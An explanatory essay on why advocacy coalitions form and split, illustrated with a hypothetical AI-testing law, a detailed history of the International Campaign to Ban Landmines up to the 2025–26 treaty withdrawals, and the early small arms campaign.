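# Why civil society coalitions on technology risk fragment, and what this means for AI safety advocacy

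## How coalitions form, agree and split

Groups that want governments or companies to control a dangerous technology often form a coalition, in which separate organisations work together on a shared goal while each keeps its own aims, money and leadership. Members may include charities, research institutes, unions, churches and professional bodies with a stake in the same law or treaty. Coalitions have formed around nuclear weapons, landmines, climate change, the running of the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some have won treaties, but many others stalled, broke down in disagreement, or stayed together only by asking for very little. Fragmentation happens when a coalition, or a whole field of groups, divides into blocs that no longer coordinate or that oppose each other.

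How much a coalition asks of its members depends a good deal on how long they intend it to last. Groups form an event coalition for a single protest or day of action. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, used the term for the alliances behind the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, which oversees the rules of international trade. More than 700 organisations took part, but such an event needs little agreement beyond a date, a place and a target. An issue coalition works for a particular law, treaty or decision and usually dissolves once its members have won or lost, though some, such as the campaign to ban landmines, continue in order to watch over what they won. *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), ORS Impact's literature scan for an American foundation, calls short-lived coalitions "coalitions of convenience" and notes that their members may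 not need to align closely in their beliefs. A permanent network has a name, usually a small staff, and members who share core beliefs about policy and work together on one question after another. These types overlap, and an alliance against a single bill can become a permanent network.

Three kinds of organisation do most of the civil society campaigning on AI. AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control over it. AI ethics groups, such as the AI Now Institute in New York, work mainly on discrimination, surveillance, labor conditions and corporate power in AI already in use. Labor unions represent workers whose jobs, pay or conditions AI changes, and they have dues-paying members and long experience of bargaining with employers. Some organisations would fit under two of these labels. An alliance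 among the three spans different movements. Beamish and Luebbers, who studied a successful alliance of environmental and peace groups, point out that partners from different movements often bring competing explanations of a problem and competing remedies, so each has to defend in joint meetings assumptions that its own members already share.

### Why groups join

A group that joins a coalition gives up some freedom to decide for itself, has to compromise, and risks blurring the identity that attracts its own supporters. ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025) weighs these drawbacks against what groups hope to gain, chiefly money, information and political contacts. Levi and Murphy compared successful and failed attempts at coalition building in Seattle and found that common interests and a common way of framing the issue were necessary but not sufficient. Representatives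 also had to see a benefit in pooling resources, and they had to be able to commit credibly to keeping their promises and resolving later disputes. Because Levi and Murphy included failed attempts, their evidence on this point is better than a study of surviving coalitions alone could provide.

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews the wider sociological literature and groups the influences on coalition formation into five categories: social ties; organisational structure; ideology, culture and identity; the institutional environment; and resources.

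Researchers stress the importance of social ties, especially bridge builders, the people or organisations with ties to several groups that would otherwise have little contact. Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer studied Win Without War, an American coalition against the war in Iraq, and found that past collaborations and the personal connections of five activists explained which organisations joined. Myra Marx Ferree and Silke Roth studied a strike by day care workers in Berlin that feminist organisations never joined. Those organisations were busy with other issues, and nobody inside them had the contacts to argue that the strike was their business too.

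Organisational structure also affects how easily a group can take part in a coalition. A group with a clear division of labour can send someone to meetings to speak for it, whereas a group that makes every decision collectively has to take each proposal back to its members. Van Dyke's earlier study of sixty years of protest on American campuses found that organisations working on several issues, such as Students for a Democratic Society, helped bring broad coalitions together.

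Ideological differences can keep groups from working together. According to Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell, American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, did not cooperate at first because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. The suffragists later changed their argument to stress what women in particular knew and could bring to politics, and the two groups then began to cooperate. But groups can share most of their goals and still stay apart. Many women's organisations of the early 1970s believed that people should campaign on their own behalf and leave others to do the same. Benita Roth attributes their failure to build coalitions across racial lines to that belief.

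The institutional environment includes political openings and threats as well as the structure of government. Brian Obach suggests that American labor and environmental groups collaborate less than they might because the government handles their concerns in two separate policy arenas, even when an issue touches both. A threat can overcome such barriers. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women that had divided along class lines came together when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. How powerful the opponent is seems to matter too. According to ORS Impact's summary of Van Dyke's campus data, a hostile university administration produced alliances within a movement, while a more powerful opponent such as the Reagan administration brought different movements together.

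Scarcity gives groups a reason to pool their resources, but coalition work takes money and staff time, and groups short of both tend to look after themselves first. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that, on balance, coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, another of Obach's cases, lasted ten years with support staff and means of communication that the unions provided. When that support declined, ideological differences and poor communication ended the network.

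### How much agreement a coalition needs

An earlier meta-analysis by McCammon and Van Dyke found that shared ideology was sometimes enough by itself to produce a coalition. *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906* (Haydu, 2012) complicates this finding. It examines the American campaign against adulterated food, which ended with the Food and Drug Act of 1906. The campaign's members wanted action for quite different reasons. Western farmers organised because they saw a threat from big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union argued that impure food led to diseased appetites and so to drink. The National Consumers' League held that women protected the household and therefore had to act politically on what it ate. The groups also disagreed about whom to blame and how much to rely on politics or on shoppers' choices. Haydu found that these differences broadened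 the coalition and helped it win the law, with women's groups acting as brokers who translated the issue for others.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile this with the rest of the literature by distinguishing coalitions according to how closely their members work together. In a loose or occasional alliance, each group can support the same bill in its own words. Groups that attend meetings together and plan joint events need to be more closely aligned, because they have to decide together on every leaflet, speaker and slogan. One of their examples is a formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands whose conflicts over strategy and framing hampered its efforts to mobilise people. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of case studies that also differ in many other ways.

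The pure food campaigners probably also benefited from agreeing that they wanted a federal law, even though they disagreed about the reasons for it. In a conflationary alliance, members share a term, such as "responsible AI", but understand it differently. Such an alliance can grow quickly because each newcomer reads its own aim into the term, but it runs into trouble as soon as someone has to draft a bill.

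### Why coalitions split

Coalitions split for many of the same reasons that keep others from forming, and for some that arise only once members start working together.

Coalition members' goals may conflict from the start, or events may bring them into conflict later. Feminists for Life had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and on campaigns against sexual and domestic violence. Feminist organisations did not often discuss abortion in the early 1970s, but it became a central question for them after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, then had more and more trouble finding partners. This could happen without either side changing its mind. Growth can also bring goals into conflict. ORS Impact reports that participants in the Global Health Technologies Coalition found that members' priorities diverged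 as the coalition grew, which began to hold up its work. They advised settling principles early and making new members apply on those terms. Coalitions can also break up when they lose a common enemy. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas describe an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its Democratic supporters had seen Republican leadership as the problem.

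Groups that agree on almost everything can still become rivals for money and credit. In *Crowded Out* (2025), the political scientists Bush and Hadden explain this rivalry among international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with a theory from organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies organisations somewhat as biologists study populations of a species. They focus on density, the number of organisations in a given population, such as American humanitarian NGOs. When there are few, a newcomer helps the rest by making the cause look more legitimate, and the older groups may fund it, work with it or bring it into their networks. Each further arrival adds less of this mutual support and more competition. Past what Bush and Hadden call the "tipping point", it makes sense for a group to treat the others as threats instead of possible partners. Groups often compete for money,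 but also for media attention, good staff and influence over policy.

Their opening example is the relief effort after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, for which the public gave a record $5.5 billion. By one count more than 400 groups were active in Indonesia, and observers saw medical staff from two field hospitals fighting over the same patient. The groups had enough money but competed for the local resources they needed to spend it, so larger donations may not end such rivalry. Groups also compete for credit. In Foreign Affairs' *The End of the Age of NGOs?* (2025), disaster relief staff describe how NGOs jockey to lead the response to a catastrophe to secure funds and media attention, which gets in the way of coordination.

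Bush and Hadden also surveyed around 200 leaders of American international NGOs. They described a hypothetical field to each leader, varying its features at random, and asked whether the leader would advise somebody to start a new organisation in it. Leaders were 34 percent less likely to say yes when the field had "a lot" of existing organisations rather than a "few", a larger effect than any other feature had, including funding. But one humanitarian executive in a focus group saw a benefit in competition. The executive described "frenemies" who bid against each other for some grants and work in consortia on others, and thought this kept everybody on the cutting edge.

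This is good evidence that crowding breeds rivalry, but only indirect evidence about coalitions. Bush and Hadden test their theory on when American NGOs start up, how narrowly they define their missions and where in the world they work, not on alliances that broke. The closest case they cite comes from Alexander Cooley and James Ron, who found that competitive pressure undermined joint action by aid groups against the misuse of refugee aid in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A group that protests alone may lose its funding to one that keeps quiet. Crowding may also weaken coalitions more slowly, because new groups in a crowded field survive more easily as specialists. In a sample of the world's international NGOs, the share of specialists rose from around 70 percent in 1992 to 80 percent in 2022. Van Dyke's campus study suggests that organisations with several issues are the ones that bring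 coalitions together, and if so, a crowded field will tend to have too few of them.

Groups also divide over tactics. Insider tactics are lobbying and expert advice within official channels, and outsider tactics are protest and public pressure. A coalition can divide the work. In a comparison of 14 protest events, Jones and colleagues found that partners brought out more people when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on mobilising. Trouble starts when one member's tactics undermine another's. A lobbyist who depends on a minister's goodwill can lose it when a partner stages a blockade, and protesters who have called a company dangerous lose credibility when a partner sits on its advisory board. Part of this disagreement is about the size and direction of the radical flank effect, which is the help or harm that a movement's more radical groups do to its moderate ones.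 Researchers have tried to measure this effect by experiment. Members will want to include or exclude the radicals depending on whether they expect help or harm.

Unequal power between members can also strain a coalition. Clifford Bob studied the Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta in Nigeria. Their leader, Ken Saro-Wiwa, was skilled with the media and won them international partners that neighbouring peoples with similar grievances failed to get. But to gain the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, the Ogoni played down their main goal of indigenous rights and autonomy and talked about environmental damage and economic exploitation instead. Van Dyke and Amos add that the mere belief that a rich member is trying to run a coalition can cause conflict. Some coalitions contain the problem by agreeing who decides what. John Krinsky and Ellen Reese studied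 alliances in which community groups left the representation of workers to the unions, which helped the partners stay together.

The target of a campaign can also break up a coalition by dealing with its members separately. A government facing a demand for strict rules may offer the most moderate member a committee seat or a mild version of the bill. A member that accepts has a decent argument for doing so, because its supporters get something now instead of a promise. Its former partners lose its influence, and the government can tell the public that it has satisfied its reasonable critics. Credible commitment, the condition that Levi and Murphy identified in Seattle, matters a great deal here because partners who do not trust each other to refuse such an offer each have a reason to accept it first.

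### The lowest common denominator

Disagreement about how strict a rule should be can leave a coalition with a weak demand or none, even without rivalry or bad faith. Suppose several groups want a law on testing AI systems before release, and they rate the strictness of every possible version from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules anyone proposes). Each group can endorse only versions within a certain range. It considers anything above that range excessive, and it won't endorse anything below it because a weak law would disappoint its supporters and give the government an excuse to stop there.

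| Group | Weakest version it accepts | Strictest version it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 10 |
| E (joins later) | 7 | 10 |

The versions that everyone accepts run from the highest figure in the middle column to the lowest figure in the last column. For the first four groups, these are D's 5 and A's 6, so all four can agree on 5–6. This is a lowest-common-denominator position, a joint demand no stronger than the most reluctant member will accept. A is the most reluctant and holds the coalition to 6, although B would go to 9 and D to 10. D's minimum is useful because it stops the coalition from settling below 5. Without D, the other three could go as low as 4.

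When E joins, the highest minimum rises to 7 while the lowest maximum stays at 6, so no demand is acceptable to every member. The coalition can keep A, do without E and ask for something between 5 and 6, or it can lose A and ask for 7, the only point that B, C, D and E share. The second demand is stronger, but A may have been the member with access to ministers. The new coalition would also have no room to bargain, because it would lose E by asking for less than 7 and C by asking for more.

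Adding a member to any coalition can narrow the common range or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it. When demands lie on a single scale, a coalition with no common demand always has at least two members whose ranges do not overlap. In this example, those members are A and E, and the other three could work with either.

The same figures show how a separate offer can split a coalition. Suppose the original four groups ask for 5, the government offers 3, and each group would settle for anything within its range. A and C would accept, while B and D would refuse. An offer of 4 would also win over B, leaving only D opposed.

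Real groups are less rigid than this, because they bluff about their limits and sometimes change them. Over years of working together, the Wisconsin network's labor and environmental members came to support action on issues where they had previously taken no stand. Decision rules matter too. ORS Impact describes an "opt-in" model, in which a central body drives strategy without full consensus on every decision and the coalition expands or contracts around particular objectives. Under this model, A, B, C and D could sign a call for 5–6 while B, D and E pressed separately for something between 7 and 9. The government would then hear two demands from overlapping groups and could treat the weaker one as the real one.

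A coalition can also keep all its members by adding issues. This widens the scope of its demand, which is the number of issues it covers. The demand's strength is how much it requires on each issue. Suppose A is a union that would accept 7 on testing if the coalition also demanded that employers give notice before replacing staff with AI. All five groups could then sign a stronger demand on testing than A would have accepted before, so the trade is a good one so far.

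But B may now ask what it gets for its own signature, and propose a rule on facial recognition. C wants limits on the water that data centers use, D wants protection for whistleblowers, and E wants companies to pay for the damage their systems do. The coalition now has six demands. If its members can arrange 60 meetings with legislators, each demand gets ten, whereas testing alone would have had all 60. Legislators can pass the easiest of the six and say that they have partly met the campaign's demands. Each new issue also has its own scale of positions, and groups that agreed on testing may find no position on facial recognition that they all accept. The easiest way to avoid that disagreement is to word the added demands so vaguely that nobody objects.

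A long list can therefore be weaker than a short one. A charter of ten AI principles covers many issues but may not oblige anyone to do anything, whereas a demand that Congress pass no law preempting, meaning overriding or blocking, state AI laws covers one issue without compromise. However, a group mainly concerned with other issues has little reason to join a coalition with such a narrow demand.

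## The campaign to ban landmines

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also had a narrow demand, yet more than 1,000 organisations joined it, because mines hindered work that many of them already did. Its coordinator, the American activist Jody Williams, recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that human rights, children's, development, refugee and medical groups had all had to change their programmes to cope with mines. Some members had no obvious connection with weapons. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger* mentions a Zen centre in Massachusetts and the Mozambican Association of Women Lawyers.

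An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams explains that campaigners singled out this weapon because, once the soldier who laid it leaves, it is as likely to injure a grandmother collecting firewood as an enemy.

The campaign began in early 1992 with two organisations and one staff member, Jody Williams. That October, six organisations formally launched it: Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and three American groups, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Five years later, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

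### A coalition without a central office

The founders chose not to set up a secretariat. Williams argues that a headquarters would have let members leave the critical work to it. Members met regularly to agree on strategy and joint actions, and each meeting produced a plan of steps they thought they could achieve. Between meetings, each organisation and national campaign chose work that suited its own mandate and its country's politics.

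This made the campaign depend heavily on communication. In the early years Williams relied on the telephone and the fax machine, which was new enough that people answered a fax sooner than a letter. Most members switched to email only in 1996, when the campaign was expanding from countries that produced mines to countries that suffered from them. Williams thinks travel and personal relationships mattered at least as much as these tools, which fits the importance sociologists give to social ties.

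The six founders formed a steering committee in 1993. They enlarged it in 1996 and 1997 as hundreds of groups joined the campaign, according to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a profile from the time of the campaign's Nobel Prize. The committee's new members included the Afghan, Cambodian, Kenyan and South African campaigns, so people from heavily mined countries helped to lead a coalition that Western organisations had started.

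Every member of the campaign signed up to the same short list of demands: an international ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and more money for clearing mines and helping survivors. Members could give their own reasons for supporting the ban, much as the pure food campaigners had done for their law, but they could not ask for a weaker ban in the campaign's name.

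The campaign was somewhat less decentralised than Williams's account suggests. Members were free to choose their own activities, but Williams, who held the coalition together, relied on one of them for her income. In *Nobel winner quits landmine campaign group*, published in The Independent, Crawshaw (1998) reported that the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid her salary and funded much of the campaign's work.

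### One weapon and a total ban

The demand was narrow because it covered a single type of weapon, and strong because it allowed no exceptions. Governments were used to much milder rules. A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, placed minimal restrictions on how armies could use mines. According to Kenneth Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000), all states agreed as late as 1994 that mines were legal. Rutherford, an American political scientist, lost both legs to a mine in Somalia and campaigned for the ban.

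The main omission was anti-vehicle mines, which armies lay to stop tanks and trucks. The German Initiative to Ban Landmines, an alliance of 17 relief organisations, objected. It argued in *Why anti-vehicle mines should also be banned* that many of these mines have such sensitive fuses that they often work just like antipersonnel mines. Some also carry antihandling devices, explosives that go off when somebody tries to disable the mine. The initiative wanted to ban every mine with antipersonnel effects, whatever its official category. Its spokesman, Thomas Gebauer, came from Medico International, one of the campaign's six founders. Reuters' *Humanitarian relief organisations call for a ban of anti-vehicle mines* reports that Gebauer demanded that Germany stop exporting anti-vehicle mines and remove them from its army's stocks. The initiative estimated that anti-vehicle mines made up around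 20 percent of all mines in the ground.

In a text that Human Rights Watch published, the initiative said that "a considerable and rising number" of member organisations shared its position. The international campaign itself strongly opposed the treaty's failure to cover antihandling devices, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Washington. But the disagreement did not break up the coalition. German groups could press their own government for a wider ban while supporting the common demand abroad, and the campaign's loose structure gave nobody the authority to stop them.

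If the campaign had also demanded a ban on anti-vehicle mines, it would probably have lost some of the governments it needed. Armies value these mines more than antipersonnel mines, and Germany, which backed the antipersonnel ban, had anti-vehicle mines in its own arsenal. Even the narrower treaty led to a dispute with the United States over anti-tank weapons that contained antipersonnel mines.

### Leaving the consensus forums

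Campaigners first sought a ban through the official review of the 1980 convention, which opened in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996. The review worked by consensus, so any government could block a proposal. It produced a stricter protocol but no ban. The protocol led some countries to stop making mines that metal detectors cannot find. Williams calls the convention a failed treaty.

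Some governments had already gone further on their own. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, and in March 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a comprehensive ban. During the Geneva talks, the campaign called on governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet as a group. Some campaigners feared the governments would "hijack" the process and weaken it. At the group's third meeting, on the last day of the review, Canada offered to host a conference to plan a ban.

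This conference took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. In the closing speech, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that the appeal surprised the governments in the room, while the campaign and the heads of the Red Cross and the United Nations supported it at once. Williams remembers that even the truly committed governments were "horrified". But they had just signed a declaration in favour of a ban and could hardly refuse to negotiate one. The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa process.

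The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a 61-member forum in Geneva that also worked by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association, it did so because Russia and China, the leading producers, were members, and because its diplomats could seek an exception there for American mines in Korea. But in February 1997 the forum adopted an agenda that did not specifically mention a landmine ban, and agreement to add one looked unlikely. Mozambique and Angola, two of the most heavily mined countries, were not members.

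In the Ottawa process, governments that wanted a total ban wrote the text first, and other governments could then accept or reject it. Because the most reluctant states no longer set the terms, supporters did not have to settle for the weakest position everyone could accept. But many of the most important military powers stayed away. Shortly before the final negotiations, the Arms Control Association's *Closing In on a Landmine Ban* listed Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Greece, Turkey, both Koreas and most of the Middle East as absent, though Greece eventually signed.

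In 1999 Human Rights Watch published the first report of the Landmine Monitor, the campaign's own research project. It found that governments held more than 250 million antipersonnel mines, of which China had about 110 million, Russia 60–70 million and the United States 11 million. None of these three had signed the treaty, so most of the world's stockpile lay outside it.

Campaigners replied that the treaty was changing behaviour anyway. The number of countries producing mines had fallen from 54 to 16, and the Monitor's researchers found no significant cross-border shipments in 1998 or early 1999. The treaty did not cause all of this, since many countries had stopped exporting before they signed and the last major shipments had been about four years earlier. The evidence that the treaty affected production is stronger, because 17 of the 36 former producers that signed had previously had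 no restrictions on production, not even a declared policy.

The campaign then opposed a weaker agreement that might have brought in the absent powers. In 1999 a group of 22 governments, including the United States, Russia, Britain and Germany, asked the Conference on Disarmament to prepare negotiations on a ban that would cover only the transfer of mines. The campaign thought a series of limited agreements would undermine the norm against having the weapon at all. It is hard to know whether it gave up much, because an attempt to start the same negotiations in 1998 had failed for lack of consensus.

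### American requests at Oslo

Governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997. The United States, which had decided to take part only the month before, asked for an exception for Korea, where it had 37,000 troops, and a waiver for "mixed" systems that scatter antipersonnel and anti-tank mines together. It also wanted an optional nine-year delay, a clause letting countries opt out, and permission to sign with reservations, which would let a country exempt itself from particular obligations.

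The campaign's slogan in Oslo was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". Its representatives sat in on the negotiations. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, recorded that they denounced an idea for deferring obligations that President Clinton had discussed with Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien. American negotiators eventually dropped the Korean exception and asked for the nine-year deferral, which would have let them keep mines in Korea temporarily. The Arms Control Association reported that the conference rejected this too. The conference could decide by vote, so the United States had no veto. It withdrew its proposals rather than force a vote it knew it would lose.

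*World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes Clinton as saying, "There is a line I simply cannot cross." He promised to seek a more realistic treaty in the Conference on Disarmament.

Conceding to the United States might have brought the world's strongest military power into the treaty, and perhaps some of its allies. But any state could have used the same opt-out clause and reservations. According to the Acronym Institute, the minimum American demands included a right to leave the treaty if attacked. A ban with such a clause could lapse just when armies most wanted to lay mines. The campaign's refusal was therefore reasonable even if it kept the United States from signing, and Williams points out that the final text was stronger than the draft that negotiations began with.

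The treaty requires members to destroy their stockpiles within four years, clear mined land within ten, and help survivors. Governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. It came into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any major treaty before it.

### The dispute after the Nobel Prize

In October 1997, between the Oslo negotiations and the signing of the treaty, the Norwegian Nobel Committee split the Peace Prize equally between the campaign and Williams. Within four months, Williams and the campaign were in a public dispute.

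Crawshaw's report of 13 February 1998 describes several quarrels, including one over strategy. Michael Leaveck, associate director of the Vietnam Veterans group, wanted the campaign to shift its focus to bringing the United States into the treaty. Williams expected the Americans to sign eventually and worried more about countries such as Angola, which had signed but seemed to be wavering. Events partly supported both of them, since Angola went on laying mines after it signed and the United States never joined. Campaigners in other countries complained of Williams's "authoritarian" leadership, and there was bitterness over the decision to keep half of the £600,000 prize, which Williams planned to spend on future work.

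A week later, Karacs (1998) reported in *Dispute freezes Nobel landmine cash*, also for The Independent, that the foundation had abruptly dismissed Williams without publicly giving its reasons. At a conference in Frankfurt, Gebauer insisted that Williams was still coordinator but would hand over the campaign's daily running to a staff member, and might become an "ambassador-at-large". The campaign could not spend its own half of the prize until its members had worked out who controlled the money. Williams's time as coordinator ended that month.

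This evidence comes from two short newspaper articles written during the dispute, which include little of the foundation's side. They do suggest two weaknesses in the campaign's design. The coalition had no central office, so nobody had clear authority to receive and distribute a large sum, which had not mattered before the prize. One member also employed the coordinator, and so could dismiss someone whom more than 1,000 organisations regarded as their own coordinator. The prize also made credit harder to share. Everyone who had worked for the treaty could claim some credit for it, but the Nobel Committee named one individual and gave that person half the prize.

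The timing probably limited the damage. Governments had already signed the treaty, so the members could no longer lose it by quarrelling. The campaign survived and successfully pushed for the 40 ratifications the treaty needed to take effect.

### The treaty since 1997

The campaign became a more conventional organisation over time. In 2011 it merged with the Cluster Munition Coalition, which opposes bombs and shells that scatter small explosives over a wide area. The ICBL describes the merged body as one organisation with two separate campaigns, so the merger did not widen either campaign's demand. Its Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor has become the main way to check whether governments respect the treaties banning the two weapons.

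The landmine treaty's membership grew for almost three decades. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 member states, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which had both joined that year. But five European members were by then withdrawing. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025 and that the parliaments of Finland and Poland had approved withdrawal the same month. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December. MAG (formerly the Mines Advisory Group) gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland's withdrawal and 20 February for Poland's. That leaves 161 members, unless others have joined or left since.

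All five governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls these withdrawals the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania planned talks on buying or making mines. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Lithuania and Finland would start production in 2026 to supply themselves and Ukraine.

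Ukraine, also a member, is trying to suspend the treaty while it fights, which the Monitor considers unlawful. A member that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, roughly the opposite of the clause the United States wanted in Oslo. The five neighbours could leave because they were at peace.

Campaigners tried to prevent the exits, but none of the five governments changed course. Several disarmament coalitions protested jointly in INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal.

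Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Syria and the civil war in Myanmar. Neither country belongs to the treaty. For the 1990s, Rutherford cites an estimate of more than 24,000 deaths a year. Estimates from that decade were rough guesses, while the Landmine Monitor counts recorded cases and must miss some, so casualties may have fallen less than these figures suggest. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports 163 square kilometres of land cleared and 115,000 mines destroyed in 2025.

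### Why the campaign succeeded

Williams gives much of the credit to the coalition's loose structure, expertise from the field, consistent message and achievable plans. Rutherford emphasises how NGOs used victims' stories and casualty figures to turn landmines into a humanitarian issue. Governments had previously given mines little thought and treated them as a military matter. Williams and Rutherford both took part in the campaign and had reason to think well of it.

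The coalition's good design was not enough by itself to win a ban. Largely the same groups demanded a total ban in May 1996, when they got a modest protocol, and again in September 1997, when they succeeded. In between, the negotiations moved to a different forum and Canada took the lead. The comparison is imperfect because the campaign was also growing and had another year to persuade people.

The campaign was partly responsible for Canada's support. *The Ottawa Process*, a set of lessons for NGOs, cites the political scientist Brian Tomlin, who found that Canadian ministers and officials needed a public mandate to change policy and that NGOs did the most to create it. Ministers also had their own reasons. André Ouellet, Axworthy's predecessor, thought it futile to pay for clearing mines while armies were laying new ones. The coalition and the supportive governments seem to have needed each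 other, so it makes little sense to divide the credit precisely between them.

The end of the Cold War helps to explain why governments banned landmines in the 1990s. The Red Cross had raised the problem in the 1970s, when the two superpowers dominated diplomacy, but it obtained only the weak rules of 1980. By the 1990s smaller states had more room to act. A Canadian official who worked on the treaty told a conference that the arms control agenda had been bare, so negotiators had few distractions. However, these conditions applied equally to every other weapon, so they cannot explain why governments chose to ban landmines in particular.

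The mines' modest military value is a better answer to that question. In The Christian Science Monitor's *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*, James Hollingsworth, a retired American general who had designed the strategy for defending Seoul, called them "more or less a nuisance" to an attacker. Rutherford also limits the lesson for other campaigns to weapons that cause humanitarian harm and have doubtful military use. Campaigners later used the same model against small arms and autonomous weapons, which armies are more reluctant to give up.

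Military value also helps to explain which countries joined. India, Pakistan and the two Koreas, which all face a hostile neighbour across a land border, stayed out. Finland, which borders Russia, was the only member of the European Union that had not signed by March 1999, and the first Monitor report named Lithuania and Poland among the signatories that might not be committed to ratifying soon. All three eventually joined, then left when the threat from Russia grew. The campaign still had the same arguments in 2025, and a treaty to support them, but these governments now wanted every possible means of defence. A commentary on ReliefWeb argues that they left more to signal determination than to gain a useful weapon. If so, even a weapon of little practical value can be hard to keep banned once governments feel threatened.

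## Small arms and autonomous weapons

Campaigners started planning a similar effort on guns in December 1997, when NGOs held a working session on small arms and light weapons during the landmine treaty's signing ceremony in Ottawa. These are weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, from pistols to machine guns. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) compares what followed with the landmine campaign. In August 1998, delegates from 33 NGOs in 18 countries met in Toronto and concluded that guns needed a "network of campaigns" rather than a single campaign. They launched the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA) in The Hague on 11 May 1999, at a peace conference where participants were also celebrating the landmine treaty's entry into force.

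The network had a good start. Many of its founders already knew each other, and Canada, Norway and other governments that had backed the landmine ban were willing to help again. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) studied six disarmament coalitions by mapping the links between members' websites, interviewing campaigners and tracing their careers. It found that much the same organisations and people ran one campaign after another. Amnesty International, Oxfam and Pax Christi, all prominent on small arms, had done little work on security before they joined the landmine campaign.

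### Why guns had no single demand

Police forces, armies, hunters and, in many countries, ordinary citizens use guns lawfully, so a total ban was not possible. Campaigners had to say which sales, owners and uses were unacceptable, and people who agreed on one of these could easily disagree on another. It was also harder to argue that the weapon itself was the problem, because a soldier can aim a rifle. The network could not limit itself to illegal guns either, because, as Brem and Rutherford point out, illegal and legal sales are closely connected.

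IANSA's members agreed on the general objective of preventing the "proliferation and unlawful use" of small arms, but understood the problem differently. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International saw it as one of abuses against civilians. Oxfam and Pax Christi treated guns as an obstacle to development and good government, while International Alert, Saferworld and two research groups, BASIC and GRIP, wanted to prevent conflicts. The landmine campaigners' reasons had varied as much, but a single ban addressed all of them, whereas each view of the small arms problem called for a different remedy.

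Members also disagreed about how much to ask for. Amnesty and Oxfam wanted a treaty with strong rules on international sales. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Human Rights Watch was wary of the political consequences of seeking a ban on transfers, given the strength of the American gun lobby. The campaign against landmines had not faced a comparable group of citizens defending private ownership.

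The friendly governments had their own projects too. Mali promoted a moratorium on light weapons in West Africa, Switzerland worked on marking guns so that investigators could trace them, and Japan sponsored a study of ammunition and explosives. These projects were useful, but together they did not produce a single text that other governments could sign or refuse.

A critic quoted by Brem and Rutherford complained that the network covered "virtually everything that comes under the umbrella of human security". Brem and Rutherford partly excused this because a complicated problem needs many kinds of expertise, but they advised the leading NGOs to set priorities. Three members, BASIC, International Alert and Saferworld, had already tried to do so in February 2000 by starting Biting the Bullet, a joint project to concentrate on goals that the coming UN conference might achieve.

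### The 2001 conference and the arms trade treaty

The UN conference met in New York from 9 to 20 July 2001. Its official subject was the *illicit* trade in small arms. At the first preparatory meeting, governments had failed to agree on a date and venue. NGOs could attend only the open sessions, although some governments included NGO representatives in their delegations.

The conference produced a Programme of Action, in which governments made legally non-binding promises to mark weapons, keep records, secure their stockpiles and destroy surplus guns. African governments had wanted the text to address civilian ownership of military weapons and sales to non-state armed groups. The United States rejected both points, and the other governments dropped them to preserve consensus.

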